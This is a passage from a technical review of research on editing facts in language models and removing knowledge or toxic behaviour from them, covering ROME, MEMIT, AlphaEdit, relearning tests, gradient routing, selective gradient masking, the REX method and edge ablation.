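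MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so no single matrix changes much. For GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, where tracing had linked the MLPs to factual recall. It first finds a hidden state after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After editing each layer, MEMIT recalculates the activations, because the edit changes the input to every later layer.

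MEMIT kept most of its performance with 10,000 facts. ROME began to deteriorate at 32 edits, and by 10,000 its scores had fallen to about 50%, the level expected from choosing between the two objects at random. However, ROME made its edits one after another while MEMIT made them all in one batch, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces. They took this to confirm that facts are stored where tracing had found them. But both peaks were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the two peaks also matched for individual facts.

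They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs in windows of five layers, then applied ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

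ROME averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so this experiment left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated it with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with four other goals, including making the true answer less likely and making it more likely. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that closely imitated it, in which the edited model had to give the true answer even with noise added to the subject. They found the same pattern when they scored rewordings and similar subjects, and when they tested GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

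So tracing does not identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact, even when the goal is to suppress that fact. Hase and colleagues still credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token and to MLPs in the early and middle layers, which are a good default for most facts. An engineer could find the same default without tracing, by trying edits at every layer. A more precise localisation method might do better, but none of these experiments tested one.

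### Why can an edit work in the wrong place?

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds the states that carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing finds places where a change to the weights can alter it. An edit can work at any point along the path the information takes through the model, so its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

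They also suggest that an edit may override the stored fact but leave it in the weights. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model output "Paris", and that vector may outweigh what other layers contribute about Seattle. In their experiments, an edit to one layer could apparently override information built up over five or ten others.

A third possibility is that the model stores several copies of a fact, which would fit the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen. But changing one copy should leave the others able to produce the old answer, so this explanation also depends on the edited copy overriding the others. Hase and colleagues also point out that it would be somewhat surprising for a fact to work equally well in many layers, because rearranging a Transformer's layers usually does great damage.

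None of these experiments settles which explanation is right. Whichever is right, a change in the model's answer doesn't show that the edit removed the original fact.

### Consequences that do not follow

If Lionel Messi joins a different team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models make such inferences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test:

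- *Logical generalisation*: if the edit makes A a sibling of B, B should also be a sibling of A.
- *Composition with the new object*: after an edit to Prince's sibling, the model should give the new sibling's profession when someone asks for the profession of Prince's sibling.
- *Composition with another subject*: the same edit should change the answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
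- *Aliases*: the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- *Preservation*: Prince's other siblings should remain his siblings.
- *Other relations*: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only test questions the model could already answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Aliases caused few problems, but logical generalisation was much harder, especially for well-known subjects. On logical generalisation, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

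The test of other relations shows damage that CounterFact can't detect. GPT-2 XL answered all of the test's questions correctly before a ROME edit, but only 37.6% of them afterwards. The shared key probably explains this, because the edit changes the layer's output whenever the subject appears, whatever the question.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three ROME-edited models. The models kept their original answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. More often, they declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. If the edits only overrode an intact fact, more of the original answers would remain, so overriding can't fully explain these errors either.

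Stating the new fact in the prompt ("Imagine that ...") worked better than editing the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could evidently draw many correct conclusions from a fact in the prompt that it failed to draw when the same fact was edited into its weights.

### How an edit distorts neighbouring facts

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues looked for the cause of such damage in a model small enough to inspect. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different circular orders and trained a two-layer Transformer on statements about which entity lies one to four steps from another. The model correctly answered over 93% of questions about statements from its training data and could also combine relations in ways it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers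 plotted its internal representations of the entities, the points formed a ring in the same order as the data.

They then used ROME to move one entity to a new neighbour. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of representations before and after the edit:

distortion = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

where D is the table of pairwise distances and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving the answer by one step cost about 2 percentage points of accuracy on relations that the edit should have left alone. Moving it by two steps cost about 67 points, and by four steps about 75. The distortion rose along with the distance, and the ring broke apart, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across edits, the distortion accounted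 for 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy.

This is consistent with the formula for L. If related entities have similar values, a more distant replacement means a longer L and larger changes for every overlapping key. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that the distortion causes the loss. A two-layer model with one tidy structure may also be unusually fragile, but they saw a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight to ten months after a given month. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the model's circular representation of the months was distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

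### What happens when the model writes its own answer

Most editing tests also make the task easier than it would be in use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that each model had got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited in the correct answers. When Llama 2 7B had to write out its answers, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with around 96% reported in earlier work. Two methods that store edits in additional modules lowered this average. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

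One cause was teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of an answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test provides "Horacio" and checks whether the model predicts "Coppola", even if the model would have begun with another name. A larger cause was that the tests cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of these shortened answers were right, but only 47.8% were right when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. It often gave the new answer and then repeated or contradicted it. Adding instructions to the prompt narrowed the gap, with 78.3% of shortened answers and 55.6% of full answers right.

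The stricter measure therefore counts both not learning the new fact and not stopping after stating it as failures. The lower numbers matter to anyone who has to use the edited model, though someone interested only in whether the edit changed the fact might prefer the higher ones.

### Damage from edits in sequence, and AlphaEdit

A deployed model would need repeated corrections, and their side effects accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects steadily deteriorated as ROME or MEMIT made successive edits. The model also forgot earlier edits, and ROME caused it to forget almost three times as many as MEMIT did. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time and then asked the models to write their answers. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions, and the models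 lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. A fine-tuning method succeeded on 23% to 53% of the edited questions, depending on the model. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits in one batch, but neither it nor fine-tuning reached 30% on Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits at any batch size.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent the damage by restricting where an edit can write. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use, known as their null space. A matrix P projects each update onto those directions. If K₀ holds the keys to protect, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so

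(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same values for the protected keys as before. A further term protects facts inserted by earlier edits.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the engineer wants to protect the key (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore a term that keeps updates small, an update restricted to this direction can still change the value of (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) keeps its value. But the value of (0, 1), which ROME had not changed, moves to (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) would leave no direction for the update. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but protecting enough keys can use those up too.

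Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence.

| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but specificity fell by more than 21 points. The proof covers only the keys in the sample, so it does not extend to neighbouring facts whose keys are outside it. Even for the sampled keys, the proof holds only approximately, because Fang and colleagues have to treat very small values as zero to obtain a usable null space.

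Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these CounterFact scores to within about one percentage point, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to architectural differences that the method doesn't account for. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general question answering and commonsense tests, and changed how they refuse unsafe requests, although the edits concerned only facts.

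CounterFact's consistency score measures whether text the model writes about a subject fits the edited fact. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit raised this score from 24.1 to 32.4 on Llama 3 8B. With the released code, Suresh and Hariharan got 3.6 before the edits and 3.4 after. The discrepancy is unexplained, but the low starting value suggests that the two teams calculated the score differently, so the edits may not have failed. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its performance on freely written answers remains uncertain.

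## Can knowledge be removed so that it does not come back?

An edit that makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris may leave whatever produced "Seattle" in the weights. This hardly matters when the goal is to correct an outdated fact, but a developer who wants to publish a model without its knowledge of dangerous viruses needs to remove that knowledge from the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may bring the knowledge back. Researchers call this removal unlearning.

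### Overwriting, blocking and erasing

Overwriting a fact makes the model give a new answer, and blocking it makes the model stop giving the old one. Erasing it goes further, so that nothing in the weights depends on the fact any longer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and a model had learned that instead. If an unlearning method erases the fact, the weights it produces should not differ predictably between the two cases:

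I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you guess the other. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate whether a real model still contains the information that was meant to be removed, so researchers look for signs of it. The simplest method is the test of generalisation, in which they ask for the fact in another wording or format, such as multiple choice. A model that passes may still reveal the fact in a format that nobody tried.

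Another test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as an athlete's sport, from a model's internal states. A probe can find information that never reaches the output, but only if the prompt activates that information. Deeb and Roger cite the example of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common method that disrupts a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. Probes do badly on models treated with RMU, yet people have extracted the hazardous knowledge from such models with carefully written prompts.

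Relearning tests check the weights more thoroughly, but retraining a model on the forgotten facts may teach it those facts again, and there is often no reliable baseline for how fast a model would learn them if none remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others that don't follow from them. If training on the dates of some events brings back the dates of others, the second set must still have been in the weights.

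They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, on the years of historical events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Gradient difference increases the model's error on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text, and training on wrong answers is a form of overwriting. For each set of questions, they then retrained the model on 628 and tested it on 157 others. Unlearned models that had lost little of their other knowledge reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. Even RMU strong enough to ruin performance on other questions left most of the historical dates recoverable.

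Gradient difference and training on wrong answers worked much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model. Accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%, close to the 31.2% scored by a model that had never seen the birthdays. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so a benchmark of invented facts can make a method look better than it is.

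The test can show that information survived but not that it is gone, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest if a method hid each one differently. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers separate evidence that quick recovery comes from the old weights. Researchers trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one. The new model behaved the same way but relearned the removed skills substantially more slowly.

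### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Knowledge may survive because the method changed the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compare two ways of choosing them. The first, output tracing, includes causal tracing and scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They argue that this favours components that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Changing those would leave the fact available to other components, which a different question might activate. The second way therefore targets the fact-lookup layers, the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's representation.

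For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on the states after every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching to find the components that directly raise the answer's logit, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

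The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen components, adding training terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text. The components chosen by lookup, by tracing and at random had the same number of trainable parameters. The experiments changed 16 or 64 facts at a time, or the sport of every athlete in one of three sports, from a set of 1,567 athletes. One experiment trained the models to forget that the basketball players play basketball.

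| Components trained | Correct sport, original wording (%) | Correct sport, multiple choice (%) | Accuracy on other athletes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 |
| Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 |

When the models were tested with the original wording, most choices of which parts to edit looked almost equally good. Multiple-choice questions showed that the tracing-based methods had mainly blocked one form of the answer. Editing the lookup layers worked best, but training the whole model, without localisation, came fairly close. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was larger when the edit assigned individual athletes a new sport. In multiple choice, models edited this way gave the new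 sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other ways. Editing the lookup layers also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact.

Tests with probes gave a similar result. After tracing-based edits, probes could still recover an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while edits to the lookup layers left the least information for probes to detect. However, this test favours the lookup layers because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose them.

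In the relearning test, the edited models were retrained on half of the athletes whose facts had been edited, then tested on the other half. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. But editing the whole model or randomly chosen components worked about as well as editing the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test could not separate the methods. It was also uninformative when the edit covered every basketball player, because relearning half of them gives away the answer for the rest.

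Guo and colleagues see these results as an answer to Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing does not predict where an edit will work. Guo and colleagues accept that finding for output tracing but argue that localisation helps when it identifies a mechanism. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Guo and colleagues also found that the location of an edit made little difference when facts were tested in their original wording. And they chose one group of layers for a whole set of facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. The new results support targeting the early MLP layers, but they don't show that each fact has its own location.

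The claim that tracing-based edits miss the lookup layers also has little direct support. To test it, the researchers learned which individual weights to set to zero to change a CounterFact answer. With causal tracing, this removed nearly the same share of weights from the MLP layers that extract answers (0.15%) as from the lookup layers (0.13%).

Nobody has an independent record of which parameters in a pretrained model hold a fact. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, comparing the parameters found by two localisation methods shows only whether the methods agree. More precise editing also hasn't solved the problem of relearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a localised method that takes about half an hour on Qwen3 8B and delays relearning, but accuracy still rose substantially with fine-tuning, and the gap to the original model narrowed as training continued.

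### Deciding during training where knowledge goes

A developer who controls training can choose in advance where a model stores knowledge, which may make it easier to remove. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models with the same data and unlearning algorithms, and finds that unlearning does less damage when a model's representations are less entangled.

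Training consists of many small updates. In the forward pass, the model predicts some text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass then calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction of change that would reduce the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of the model learn from which text by blocking some of these gradients. For an activation a and a mask m, the layer passes on

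m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the prediction stays the same. If m is 1, learning proceeds normally. If m is 0, the text can't change the weights behind a by this route.

To make knowledge removable, they follow three steps:

1. Expand: add spare neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on everything, but on selected tokens of the unwanted text, reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
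3. Ablate: delete the spare neurons, then train briefly on text worth keeping to repair the damage.

Researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They wanted the model to be poor at predicting these forest stories. The usual alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted stories out of training. Filtering works well if all of them are labelled, and in that case it also produced the model most resistant to relearning from 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better. However, it made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

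Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned something about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. This reduces the error on those stories, so training does less to teach the other neurons about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that dimension.

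The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. Some of the damage was therefore specific to virology, and it extended to words outside the list of 20. But retraining on two examples is a weak test of whether the knowledge comes back, and the remaining difference is small.

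### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that less knowledge ends up in the rest of the model. They first divided each layer's parameters into a removable part and a permanent part. In their largest model, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. During training, they treated each text according to its label.

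| Text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | Whole model | Removable part only |
| Labelled for keeping | Removable part set to zero | Permanent part only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Both parts |

After training, they permanently set the removable part to zero. The model has already been trained to work without it on the text labelled for keeping. They calculate all gradients normally, then discard those for the permanent part. Cloud and colleagues instead block gradients partway through the model, which distorts learning in earlier layers and lets the unwanted text update some weights.

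To measure how much knowledge still escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. These figures may be too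 low, because removing part of a model can raise the loss just by making certain words extremely improbable. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments but not in these.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. They compared this method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each model, they calculated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, selective gradient masking reduced this amount by 99%, and the filters reduced it by 95% to 96%.

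| Method | Computation lost on related subjects | Computation lost on general subjects | Training steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 7% | 10% gained | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | 15% gained | 350 |
| RMU, after ordinary training | – | – | 50 |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the same amount of training covered fewer topics. Masking therefore has a drawback that filtering doesn't, but it preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did.

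The relearning result is the most important one here because the filtered models provide a baseline that such tests often lack. The masked model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology or related subjects, and seven times as long as the model treated with RMU. It resisted relearning slightly better than the weakly filtered model, but part of that advantage may exist because it was a weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally poor on general text, the difference disappeared late in retraining.

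In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small MLP module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each subject on or off in the same model, so one training run replaces five. At every size, removing modules gave results close to training a separate model on filtered data, including after retraining on about half a million tokens.

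When only half the data had labels, the method again did better than filtering. On the removed subjects, an 800-million-parameter model trained with the method did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The 60% figure is this high partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

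### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods all require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to give an existing model a removable part. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, every layer has 256 experts and uses eight per token. Despite the name, an expert does not usually correspond to a subject, and Roland and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training does not reliably separate subjects by expert.

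The method, REX, therefore creates the separation:

1. Add eight new experts to each layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Weaken the originals of these copies.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the old ones, without access to the new. Extra penalties teach the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
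3. Delete the new experts and apply RMU to what remains.
4. Put the new experts back for any later training, then delete them again before publishing the model.

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The later training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and excluded life-science material.

| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
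|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same model after later training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Later training with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone, tuned separately, after later training | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

The new experts hold some of the knowledge. Deleting them lowered Intern-S2's accuracy by 15 points, compared with half a point for deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts. But most of the hazardous knowledge remained elsewhere in the model, and RMU then had to suppress it.

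Jin and colleagues emphasise that REX keeps accuracy low after later training. This holds when the developer does that training with the new experts in place, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. Without them, accuracy rose to between 56% and 65% after training on data unrelated to biology. This is much better than RMU alone, but it suggests that REX largely blocks access to the knowledge rather than removing it. Less came back on a similar test of cybersecurity knowledge, where accuracy stayed below 36% even without the new experts.

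Removal also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 82.4% to 77.2% before later training. Most of the decline was in biology and health subjects, which overlap with the knowledge the researchers wanted to remove.

### Labels, access and scale

Editing the lookup layers requires the weights and a list of facts to remove. A developer can do it at any time, but "everything useful for making a virus more dangerous" does not specify which facts to edit. Guo and colleagues tested this on facts about at most a few hundred athletes at once, in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

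Gradient routing and selective gradient masking can remove knowledge of a whole subject, but the developer has to choose the subject before pretraining and label at least part of the data. Labelling is hard to do well. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but fewer than half of those it flagged were hazardous. Absorption makes missed documents less of a problem, but it doesn't help developers decide where useful biology ends and dangerous biology begins. Roland and colleagues also note that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap too much.

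REX works on an already pretrained mixture-of-experts model and needs only examples of hazardous and ordinary text. It is the only one of these methods tested on a model as large as 35 billion parameters, but it leaves the most unwanted knowledge in the model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also avoids new pretraining. It freezes a pretrained model and routes later learning into small added modules, on models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. This can isolate what the model learns from then on, but it can't remove what the model already knew, because the original weights don't change.

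A user could still paste the missing information into a prompt even if erasure were complete. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data, and they recommend masking as one safeguard among several.

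## Can a bad behaviour be removed by cutting a few connections?

Toxic language is harder to specify than a fact the model should forget, and a developer may have only a small set of examples of what the model should stop doing. Li and colleagues designed targeted edge ablation for this situation. It leaves the weights unchanged and cuts a few connections between components whenever the model runs. Cutting 12 connections in GPT-2 Small made its writing noticeably less toxic and barely affected its other predictions, but much of the toxicity remained.

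### Learning which edges to cut

Their graph of GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 12 of these edges, far too many to try. Li and colleagues therefore give each edge an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1, so that the receiving node gets

w × actual output + (1 − w) × replacement

The replacement is either zero or the sending node's average output. Every w starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts this set of weights, called a mask, and nothing else in the model, to minimise

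loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × amount cut

The minus sign rewards masks that make toxic text harder to predict. The constant α sets the size of this reward, and λ sets the penalty for cutting edges. (The paper's formula for the penalty adds up the weights of intact edges, which would encourage cuts, but the accompanying text describes a penalty that discourages them.) The penalty increases during training, so the search can first find cuts that reduce toxicity and then undo the unnecessary ones. At the end, the researchers fully cut every edge whose weight is below a threshold and restore the rest.

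The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The toxic text consisted of comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, had scored above 0.9 out of 1.

Fine-tuning could be used for the same goal, but it can change over 100 million parameters, and Li and colleagues worry that the model would just memorise the toxic examples. The web pages probably contain some toxic text too, and the objective rewards the model for continuing to predict it well. The model could meet both parts of the objective by memorising the 4chan comments, without losing the toxic behaviour. A mask that can only switch off existing connections is much less able to memorise examples.

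### What the cuts achieved

To test the altered models, Li and colleagues gave them toxic prompts and scored the completions with Detoxify, another automatic classifier. They reported separate results for the worst prompts, on which the original model had scored above 0.9. They also measured the loss on ordinary text that followed toxic text, since a model that has learned to predict toxic text badly might keep predicting badly when the text becomes ordinary again.

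| GPT-2 Small | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss, toxic text | Loss, ordinary text | Loss, ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (replaced with zero) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (replaced with averages) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
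| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The 12 cuts lowered toxicity by 28% on average and by 40% on the worst prompts. On ordinary text, the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell by only about 1.6% in relative terms. The 84 cuts lowered toxicity further, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

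Joint fine-tuning uses the same objective without the penalty on cuts and changes the model's weights directly. It removed almost all the toxicity and did not harm performance on ordinary text alone. After toxic text, however, the loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell about sixteenfold. The toxicity test uses toxic prompts, so the toxicity score of 0.009 may partly reflect a model that can no longer write coherently after reading one. Gradient ascent, which trains the model only to predict toxic text badly, ruined the model.

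Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model to be more toxic, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Li and colleagues write that the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure, but in their table task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more. This matters because they define removing a behaviour as raising the loss on examples of it. By that definition, the 12 cuts achieved very little, and the 84 cuts made the model slightly better at predicting toxic text.

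The altered model predicts other people's toxic comments about as well as before, but produces less toxic text of its own. This is probably because most words in a toxic comment are ordinary. If a few offensive words drop from first to second place among the model's predictions, its completions can change a lot with little effect on the average loss.

The method came closer to complete removal in a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. Given 30 examples of the digit 3, it cut 400 of about 38,000 edges, each a single weight. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

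### Why the 12 edges are not a toxicity circuit

Li and colleagues looked for edges whose removal would reduce toxicity, not for a circuit that could produce toxic text by itself. They never tested whether the 12 edges could do so with the rest of the model ablated, and the edges almost certainly couldn't. The results also don't show what the edges carry. One edge might promote swear words directly, while another might carry the information that the prompt is hostile. Cutting the 12 edges doesn't remove the behaviour completely either, since the remaining toxicity score of 0.328 means that other routes still produce toxic text.

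Some of the effect may also come from replacing the cut edges' values with zeros. The version that used averages instead needed 84 cuts, but it also had a different α, so the two counts are hard to compare. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids zeros because a component may malfunction when its input is unfamiliar, even if the missing edge was unimportant.

Li and colleagues report no comparison with random edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, does include one. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges cut the models' performance on the task to less than a tenth of its original level, while ablating other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. For toxicity, such a test would be most useful on the worst prompts, those with the highest original scores, because almost any disturbance to the model could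 have lowered their average.

The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one small language model, and relies on a classifier to score the outputs. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied a related behaviour, social bias, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They ranked edges by their estimated effect on how the models complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so". A small share of the edges, mostly in a few layers, accounted for much of the bias. But the important edges changed when the researchers reworded the sentences or fine-tuned the models, even on unrelated data. Disrupting these edges reduced the bias but also made the models worse at recognising names and judging grammar. A developer might therefore have to repeat the search after every update to a model, and disrupting the edges could still damage other abilities.

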